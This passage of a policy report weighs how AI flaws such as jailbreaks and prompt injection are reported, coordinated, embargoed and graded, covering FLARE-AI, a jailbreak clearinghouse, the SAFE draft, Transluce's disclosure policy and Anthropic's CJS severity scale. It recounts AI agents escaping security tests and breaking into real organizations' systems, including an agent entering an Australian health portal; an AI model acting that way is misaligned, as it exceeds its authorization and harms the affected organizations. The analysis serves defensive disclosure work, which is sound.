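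The saving is probably smaller, because many of the 60-odd answers repeat each other and a reporter can paste them. Recipients may also ask questions that the six fields didn't cover. But even someone who filled in all 30 fields on FLARE-AI's longest path would do about half the work.

The CERT/CC and CISA forms account for just over half of all the answers required, while the three developers' forms together require only 17 or 18. A tired reporter is therefore likely to skip the two coordinators, whose job is to pass the report on.

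Few flaws would qualify for all seven forms. CISA's form is for security incidents, and Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks. Someone reporting a jailbreak that works on several models may have fewer forms to fill in, but only because some of the affected companies have no suitable place to send it.

Contracts can also stop a report from spreading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which forbid participants to disclose even resolved findings outside the program without consent. OpenAI's equivalent program puts all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. It is unclear whether someone who signs either agreement may warn a second developer about the same jailbreak. If they may not, a shared form won't help them. Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5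 avoids this problem by explicitly letting researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

### What CERT/CC already does for AI

CERT/CC can already coordinate some of these reports. Its form accepts vulnerability reports about any company's system, including AI systems, and its staff can contact several vendors about the same case, as they do for ordinary software.

CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities within its existing process, according to Longpre and colleagues, two of whom work there. They cite a 2024 paper by Householder and others on lessons from coordinating such cases. CERT/CC also publishes its vulnerability notes in a standard machine-readable format, so a company's security software can process them automatically. Householder's earlier work includes Vultron, a formal model of how a case moves between states when many vendors and coordinators are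 involved. Tracking those states becomes important when one developer has fixed a jailbreak and another hasn't yet reproduced it.

Many AI researchers don't know about CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues found that they were even less aware of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts were. CERT/CC's form is also meant for vulnerabilities, so it doesn't suit reports about a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine or a biased hiring tool. The AI Vulnerability Database and the AI Incident Database accept some of these problems, but Longpre and colleagues don't say that either has a process for sharing reports with affected companies. Mozilla's 0DIN does accept hazards and coordinate with vendors, but it is a bounty platform with its own commercial terms and scope.

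For security flaws, sending more AI reports to CERT/CC may be quicker than building a new institution. A new institution would add more for bias, medical errors and other harms that don't involve breaking into a system.

### Four designs

The best-known proposal is the Disclosure Coordination Center from the 2025 position paper. The others are FLARE-AI's routing system, the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026, and two exchanges run by industry. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE.

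| Design | Who runs it | Who may submit | Who receives reports | What stays secret | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | A new central body | Researchers and users | Developers, data providers, hosting services, app makers and agencies; later the public | Sensitive flaws, for a period the center sets | No funder named |
| FLARE-AI routing | The researchers who built it | Anyone | Organizations the reporter selects | By default, no central copy exists | Recipients bear their own integration costs; no bounty |
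| Jailbreak clearinghouse | An independent organization | Users and researchers who pass identity checks | All affected labs and relevant government bodies | Full prompts and harmful outputs; other details until the embargo ends | Labs fund the bounty; running costs unassigned |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | An industry association | Member companies | Other members | The extent of use, at least | No public breakdown |
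| SAFE (draft) | A neutral working group | Participating organizations and researchers | SAFE and affected organizations; sometimes the public | Initial incident reports | No funder named |

The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would have the widest list of recipients. Longpre and Appel include app developers and the sites that host or distribute models, because a developer's fix may not reach a product that uses an older copy of the model. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw from the public and handle requests for more time. Individual researchers, who may be facing several companies' lawyers alone, would no longer have to make that difficult decision. But the center would need enough standing for those companies to accept its decisions, and in the year after the proposal, Longpre and Appel built a reporting tool instead.

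#### FLARE-AI leaves the choice to the reporter

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. It suggests the developer of any model she names, CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. She can change the selection, and FLARE-AI is designed to then send the report through the recipients' own software connections or official email addresses. People who would rather send reports themselves can use a separate page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each.

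This arrangement respects the reporter's wishes but relies on her knowledge. If she has tested a jailbreak on two models, the software cannot discover that it works on eight more. Someone would have to run the attack on the other models, and a coordinator with staff and accounts at each company could do that more easily than a lone researcher. FLARE-AI handles products built from a flawed model even less well. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), shared training data or dependence on another company's API.

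FLARE-AI's server stores no reports by default, yet the paper describes tools that would let recipients retrieve past reports, export them in bulk and send status updates to reporters. Those tools seem to require some server to store the report, or at least who sent it. If FLARE-AI keeps no records, it can deliver a warning but can't later tell the reporter which developers still haven't fixed the flaw. The paper's survey table doesn't list FLARE-AI as offering a route to public disclosure, so that job, too, falls to the reporter or one of the recipients.

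Accounts of how much FLARE-AI delivers also differ. The paper describes automatic delivery in the present tense. Zhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that delivery was "not fully active." They said that the demo produced a target list and a file to download for most recipients, and that only a few organizations that had agreed to take part were receiving reports. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a tool that routes submissions directly into CERT/CC's process. Both accounts can be true if CERT/CC is one of those few organizations, which would fit Carnegie Mellon's description of a link to its VINCE platform. Neither account lists the active recipients. Until the designers publish such a list, a reporter with an urgent flaw should also contact the affected developers directly.

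#### A clearinghouse for dangerous jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organization that covers a narrower class of flaws, jailbreaks, but does much more than forward reports. It would accept jailbreaks from outside researchers year-round. Its staff would grade each one against a common standard, with help from specialists who could judge whether, for example, a model's answer about a pathogen was dangerous. They would then notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. The researcher would receive credit and a bounty, and could publish an account of the work afterwards.

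In return, the clearinghouse would help labs share fixes. It could host examples of attacks for companies to use in training classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Without this, a small lab might receive a good description of a jailbreak but not know how to block it.

Submitters to the clearinghouse would have to prove who they are. This makes sense when a report contains a working method of getting weapons advice, but it would exclude people who can't safely give their names, perhaps including employees of the companies concerned. FLARE-AI's open form could therefore take most flaws, while the clearinghouse takes the few whose details are dangerous.

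Both authors have experience of the present system. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A clearinghouse might have found a person to call. Where FLARE-AI relies on an official email address, even a perfectly formatted report could go to the same inbox.

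### The industry exchanges

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of these arrangements that already connects the leading developers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share data on jailbreaks and ways to block them. If Anthropic learns of a jailbreak that probably works on Google's model too, it can warn Google under the agreement.

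Companies do not make public how often they share reports this way, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish figures. Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of such sharing, but they studied public forms and policies, which might not reveal private exchanges. Outside researchers cannot check whether their reports were passed on. Annual totals, such as the number of jailbreaks shared and how many recipients found that their models were affected, would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing how any jailbreak works.

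#### What SAFE would ask of its members

SAFE came from a different group of companies, after AI agents escaped from security tests and broke into real organizations' systems. The Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft for comment on August 4, 2026. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says the alliance has more than 120 member organizations. Contributors from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, a victim of one of the break-ins, helped write the draft.

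According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without authorization or breached confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorized. An operator couldn't avoid reporting by saying that the agent or the operator's staff believed the target was a simulation.

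The draft sets a timetable for each case:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organizations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on the fix | 90 days |

The 72-hour rule comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also notes that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the 30-day report.

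SAFE's members would keep the agent's prompts, records of the tools it used, and its permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares this evidence to an aircraft's flight recorder, and he and the Linux Foundation cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. SAFE would study reports from many companies, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish advice or reusable tests. Reporting to the NASA system is voluntary, but SAFE's members would agree to report certain events by a deadline.

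Near misses are probably the most useful part of the plan. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that companies never publish cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. Another company running a similar agent would want to know before its own agent got through. He also argues that software disclosure is a poor fit for these failures because there is no patch to issue or vulnerability identifier to publish.

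Current disclosures give other companies little useful information. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents. The median time from the first event to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures revealed the exact model and version of the agents. Without that information, a company can't easily tell whether it runs the same agent. Manifold benefits from concern about AI agents, but anyone can check its count against the published disclosures.

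SAFE would be less useful to the researcher with a transferable jailbreak. Independent researchers could take part, but the reporting duties that Axios describes cover what an AI agent has done or nearly done. A researcher who gets five chatbots to give harmful advice in a controlled test may have no incident to report. A flaw-reporting system covers an earlier stage of the problem, so it could warn companies before an agent does anything wrong, which SAFE could not.

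#### Who has joined, and who hasn't

In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and there seems to be no public sign that SAFE has begun taking reports. The alliance is growing, and Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, says in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that hundreds more companies are waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

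But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused the incidents that prompted the plan. A member that uses one of their models could report what happened in its own systems, but it couldn't see the developer's internal tests or retrain the model. On September 16, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing its models' unintended behavior, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company said then that no industry-wide framework with explicit standards existed, and that it planned to develop clearer criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

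A breach in Australia shows why the membership matters. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, by email to a public mailbox. It has since accepted that it should have acted faster. SAFE's draft would have required prompt notice, but only from members. A coordinator with an up-to-date list of government security contacts could also have helped deliver the warning once OpenAI was ready to give it, but would not have shortened the weeks of delay before that.

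### The case against a central body

A central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. One break-in could give them working jailbreaks for every major model, along with the names of the researchers who found them. Longpre and colleagues raise this danger and respond that FLARE-AI keeps no store, but each recipient still has a copy of the report. If each of a dozen recipients had a 2% chance of leaking it, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. The PHP embargo began to fail this way, through people and companies with advance information.

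Sharing widely is therefore risky with or without a central body. The best protection is to give each recipient only what it needs. FLARE-AI's design includes controls that would send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. A central body could go further and withhold a working attack until a developer had confirmed who would handle it. The risk is a good reason to keep the most dangerous jailbreaks out of a general-purpose database, but it isn't enough reason to avoid coordination, since CERT/CC has held details of unfixed software flaws for decades.

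Competitors may also refuse to share. A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model gains little by helping a rival, and could embarrass itself. Weatherford told Tech.eu that market pressure will always lead somebody to ask whether sharing is best for their company, and he pointed to the alliance's size as a sign of its standing. But a long membership list is weak evidence that companies will share, because joining is much easier than admitting to a breach. His colleague Julien Soriano told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback", but he said this within a week of the draft's release, before anyone had to report anything.

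Outside reporters partly solve this problem. When a researcher or coordinator sends the same report to every affected developer, no developer has to volunteer information to a competitor. Changing the bounty contracts would help more than any new software, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for exceptions that let researchers warn other labs and government bodies. Sharing flaws that companies find themselves would still depend on the Forum's agreement or something like SAFE.

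Companies may fear lawsuits too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. SAFE's draft has no formal safe harbor for companies that report their own incidents, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to join. With an independent coordinator, a record of the warning would exist whether or not the company replied, so ignoring the report would protect the company less. This may make companies more willing to answer reports but less willing to join.

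A more practical objection is the burden on small companies. A large developer can connect its systems to FLARE-AI so that reports arrive already sorted, while a startup with no security team may get an email that nobody reads. The email option and downloadable file are only partial remedies. A central body with its own staff could call the startup, explain the flaw and put the startup in touch with a company that had fixed the same problem. It may therefore serve small companies better than automatic routing, provided someone pays for the staff.

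The proposals are weakest on who would pay and who would be in charge. The clearinghouse would grade flaws in the products of the labs that fund its bounties. Splitting the cost among several labs would stop any one of them from controlling the clearinghouse, but they might all prefer lower severity grades and slower publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time each developer took to fix them would let outsiders notice if the grades looked too low. It would help more if the people who hired the clearinghouse's director did not work for the labs.

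Under SAFE's draft, governance would be independent, and no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. The Linux Foundation is a sensible host, since it already runs projects shared by competitors. But the companies that wrote the draft also sell AI and security products, and Weatherford said NVIDIA wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws. Governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". That may reassure companies that confidential reports won't go straight to a regulator, but it leaves the public's representatives with no vote on what SAFE publishes.

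## When a flaw is made public, and who judges its severity

After the affected developers receive a report, someone still has to decide when to tell the public about the flaw. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a chatbot help with cyberattacks, and also finds that the chatbot tells people in distress whatever they want to hear. Attackers could use the jailbreak as soon as she published it. But if she doesn't disclose the flattery, people will go on trusting the chatbot's advice, and the developer will have little reason to fix it quickly.

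Participants in the consultations differ on this trade-off. Cohen and Sherrets favor a "default to disclosure", as in software, for flaws that independent evaluators find. Longpre and Appel want to inform the public after a delay. They warn that disclosing a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when the flaw is transferable, presumably because the same method may still work on other companies' models.

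### Why a fixed embargo fits badly

A software embargo ends naturally when the vendor releases a corrected version, but an AI developer may only partly fix a jailbreak. Suppose the researcher's jailbreak works on 40 of every 100 harmful requests when she reports it. Sixty days later, the developer has retrained its filter and the jailbreak works on 4. An attacker now needs about 25 attempts on average to succeed once, instead of two or three. This is an improvement, but a script can make 25 attempts in minutes, so the researcher and developer could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw is fixed.

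Such remaining flaws are normal, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A safeguard only approximates the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Better data can make it more accurate, but some of the boundary stays exploitable. CNAS adds that developers can harden their defenses enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum, so delaying disclosure can still help.

For some models, a fix never reaches everyone because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* describes an ETSI standard under which developers should have contingency plans for models they can't easily update. Such a plan might help deployers protect their own products, but it can't set a date after which publishing the flaw is safe.

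The flattery has no single fix either. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said at the 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation that an AI system's harms are hard to mitigate because the mechanisms behind them are hard to identify. An embargo on this finding would also protect very few people, since no attacker is waiting to use it.

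### How Transluce decides

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that evaluates AI models, treats these two kinds of finding differently. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, version 1.0 of which dates from August 27, 2026, a reproducible flaw is a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
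2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful help from it.
3. A specific technical fix exists, and making it is feasible.

Ordinary security bugs generally qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that let users get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first and the public later. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days before going public, about a month less than is usual for software. The two sides can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. Transluce may also warn other companies whose systems are likely to have the same flaw.

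Most of what Transluce studies falls into a second category, behavioral flaws, which include flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce gives developers no standard notice of these flaws and decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer beforehand. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

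The chatbot's recommendation of dangerous doses of a common medicine would probably be a behavioral flaw, because it harms patients without any attacker. Patients who knew about it could choose another product, and criminals would gain little from the news, so Transluce would have good reason to publish quickly. The decision is harder for a model that grooms minors, because parents need the warning but publicity could also attract abusers to that model.

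On a strict reading of the third condition, a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to block isn't a security vulnerability, so the developer can't count on any notice, even though such a jailbreak is more dangerous than one with a ready fix. An exception for hazardous information deals with much of this problem. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when no one can feasibly patch the system, and may tell the developer more than it tells the public. Transluce then judges how long to withhold those details from the public.

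Transluce may also hold back some of its attack examples so that it can test later whether the developer fixed the broader problem. It may give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, but that incentive would be a poor reason to surprise a company with a dangerous jailbreak, because the victims of an attack might have nothing to do with the company's behavior.

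These exceptions make it easier to choose a date. An evaluator can announce early that a flaw exists, which systems have it and how often it appears, while keeping the prompts that trigger it private for longer. But outsiders can't check the claim without the prompts, so a developer can dismiss it more easily and the public has to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators who wrote it

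Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. Requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during evaluations. Two evaluators could apparently set very different deadlines and both comply.

The rest of the standard mostly covers the conditions an evaluator works under. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the main requirements. The evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model and ideally access to its internals, along with enough computing power and time to test thoroughly. The evaluator must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 can only be applied to evaluators who already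 have sufficient access. It is therefore of little use to someone who finds a jailbreak at home through an ordinary account.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. AEF-1's named authors include Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster, George Balston, Seth Donoughe, Samira Nedungadi and Michael Chen, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Stosz chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Transluce's own staff helped write the rule it is following, so its compliance is less impressive than an outsider's would be.

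*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard, though these may not include the one on disclosure. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the Forum had twelve members by November 2026.

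Joining the Forum is weaker evidence of adoption than putting the standard into practice. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, says it co-developed and adopted AEF-1 and follows it in every assessment. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information. Developers have no authority to remove unfavorable results, and SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These rules about what to publish are useful, but they set no deadline like Transluce's 60 days.

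Bak-Coleman's main objection concerns the evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator that hopes to test the company's next model may therefore accept a longer delay before disclosing flaws in the current one, even if it has published a good disclosure policy.

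### Confidentiality agreements

Contracts can also override a disclosure policy. Transluce makes an exception for evaluations in which it has privileged access to a system and has signed a non-disclosure agreement, promising only to try to follow the spirit of its policy within the agreement. FAR.AI, the testing organization that Adam Gleave leads, is stricter. In *We are committed to transparency*, it keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold a vulnerability until the developer has patched it, but it won't withhold one to spare a particular company competitive harm.

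An individual who joins a bounty program usually has less bargaining power. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers must apply for a place in OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bounties and sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA covers even resolved findings, and OpenAI's covers "communications", so a researcher who thinks OpenAI graded her report unfairly presumably can't publish the exchange.

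Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there is a serious safety reason for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak for weapons advice before the developer has fixed it, people could die. They also note Anthropic's argument that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. That is a good reason to pay for reports, but it doesn't by itself justify permanent silence. Developers could add that "resolved" means less for a jailbreak than for a software bug, since the same method might work on a competitor's model or on the developer's next one.

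Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the current agreements do more for companies' reputations than for the public. Under the older software norms, researchers could still warn affected parties in private during an embargo. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite hostile comments on the Hacker News forum about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty for biological risks, including one from a person put off by the NDA. These few comments show that some skilled researchers object, but not how many stay away.

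Their proposed agreement would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. After a fix or a set period, the researcher could describe the work in general terms, and she could notify governments and other affected developers. This seems a fair compromise because it meets most of the safety concern. Even a general description might give a skilled attacker a hint, though, so someone would have to check it before publication. Anthropic already accepts cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without an NDA, so it evidently doesn't consider permanent silence necessary for every dangerous flaw.

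Both critics have a personal stake. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organization MATS, is the researcher whose report to xAI got only an automated reply. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for governments, including the EU AI Office. It caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its revenue, which limits the conflict of interest without removing it. Organizations like FAR.AI would be obvious candidates to do the independent grading the two propose, so Gleave could gain from it. But he is also criticizing companies that give FAR.AI work and access, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

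### Developers grade their own flaws

A report's severity grade can determine how quickly a developer works on the fix, how much it pays for the report and how concerned others should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that AI developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics they don't publish, and that a jailbreak graded most severe at one company might get a very low grade at another. Even FAR.AI finds that developers dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

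Developers have a reason to prefer low severity grades, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak graded "critical" would undercut that claim. They also have reasons to grade accurately, since a low grade on a dangerous flaw could delay the fix and lead to an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw on experience and describe a plausible motive, but they don't count the reports that developers graded too low. Outsiders could hardly produce such a count, because both the rubrics and the reports are secret.

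Governments have the same difficulty. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a narrow jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said afterwards that the incident showed there was no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). It proposed a shared scale on June 30 (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*) and had published a draft by July 4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

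### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Anthropic is developing the framework, known as CJS, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its joint cybersecurity effort. The draft has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

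| Axis | What it measures | When the score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The output helps experts as well as novices |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | The same technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The model does more of the work |
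| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Graders can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with other open findings.

This rule stops a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. Capability gain has the most influence, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Suppose a jailbroken model suggests ten ways into a system and two of them work. The reporter may see two serious attacks, while the developer may point out that only an expert could tell which two work. Under the draft, that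 need for expertise lowers the score.

The severity score also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. In December 2021, this would have been a serious jailbreak, assuming no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds no capability, and its severity level is zero. This is sensible, but graders must decide which tools attackers already have. If a rival company's model gives similar help after a similar jailbreak, counting that model as an existing tool would make the flaw look less serious because it is widespread.

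Publication can also raise the score, because a technique can get a zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, then the full score once it is public. A developer can therefore cite its own scale as a reason for secrecy. A leak could also change the score overnight, which matters to anyone who uses it to set an embargo.

Anthropic wrote the draft soon after losing access to its market over a reportedly narrow jailbreak, and the breadth axis gives narrow jailbreaks lower scores. The axis is reasonable, since a technique that works on many targets can do more damage, and graders can still raise the level for one severe output. But other companies and governments should test the scale on real cases before accepting it. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because their impact is hard to assess, and an agreed scale would weaken that excuse, at least for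 cyberattacks.

For now, Anthropic reviews the cyber jailbreaks that researchers submit for Fable 5. The draft doesn't assign grading to an outside body or provide an appeal. It also covers only cybersecurity, so a researcher with a jailbreak that produces biological weapons advice, or with evidence of a biased hiring tool, would need a different scale. Anthropic calls this an early draft and has invited criticism from academia, industry, civil society and governments.

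### What an appeal would add, and cost

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish a severity rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply, and ideally to let reporters appeal to an independent expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in published totals. A company that overruled 15 of 20 experts in a year would face questions, even if every jailbreak stayed secret. The totals would also provide evidence, now missing, about whether developers grade flaws too low.

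A dangerous flaw shouldn't go unfixed during an appeal over whether its severity is high or critical, so the developer should start work at the higher of the two proposed grades. Each appeal also gives one more person a working attack, and specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks are scarce. Appeals could be limited to disputes that would change the payment, the deadline or the decision to warn others, which would keep the number down.

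Independent experts may be harder to find than to pay for. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warns that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. No AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. These rules would suit appeals too, although they would probably disqualify many of the people who know most about a particular model.

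A government could grade severity instead. CNAS recommends that the US government collect reports of new jailbreak incidents in one place and assess their severity itself. Officials have less reason to please a company because their income doesn't depend on contracts with developers. But they still need the company's cooperation to test a model before release, and they may have political reasons to exaggerate or downplay a flaw. A company whose product they suspend would want its own way to appeal.

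## What developers and deployers have adopted

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that, in August 2025, more than a third gave outsiders no way to report even an ordinary security bug. The title quotes Google's reason for sending some reports about AI to a separate channel.

### How the vendor study worked

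Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories such as AI models, code assistants and data science platforms. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, DeepSeek and Huawei. It leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, so most insurers, banks and hospitals aren't in it.

The researchers looked for each company's policy where someone with a flaw to report might look, checking security.txt files (a standard way for a website to name its security contact), three bounty platforms, search engines and the company's own site. They found a policy or contact for 168 companies and nothing for the other 96. They may have missed a few, but a channel that trained researchers can't find after several searches is of little use to anyone else.

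The researchers sorted each policy into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Forty-eight companies explicitly mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers divided the relevant text from these companies into 422 passages. Two researchers separately labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then labeled the rest. Using old copies of the policies from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs, the researchers also found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and August 2025.

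### What the 264 vendors offered

Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying for them, and 8% gave only an address or a similar contact. The remaining 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Companies that make AI models did best, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel, while 68% of data science platforms had no channel.

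Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive (46).** Nine of these explain in some detail which AI reports they want. Another 29 mostly add AI products or the names of attacks to an existing list, and eight send AI reports to an unpaid form or email address.
- **Silent (115).** These have a way to report flaws but haven't updated their policies for AI.
- **Restrictive (103).** These have no channel or refuse AI reports.

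"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, since 96 of its members had no reporting channel at all. Only seven had a policy that excluded AI reports, and one of those, the digital bank Nubank, called the exclusion temporary. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, though not enough to change the overall picture. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 whose policies address AI, five more than the 48 whose policies reportedly mention AI flaws.

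Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what a model reads, is in scope in 71% of the 14 policies that name it. Most of the 264 companies never mention it.

| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Accepted, where named | Accepted, of all 264 vendors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 4% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 4% |
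| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% | 1% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | under 1% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, which is what one gets by dividing the one policy that accepts it by the six that exclude it, instead of by all seven. The paper also gives 42% for harmful output in one place and 45% in another. The numbers are so small that the rate for hallucination would double if one more company accepted it.

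The last column gives minimum counts, because a company can accept reports of AI flaws under general terms that never mention AI. Still, only three companies had said in writing that they wanted reports of jailbreaks. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened their own property. Nine of the ten policies that mention model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, put it in scope.

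The companies that excluded AI flaws gave familiar reasons. Eight wanted to see a demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, and five worried they couldn't reproduce the flaws. Only two said they couldn't patch them.

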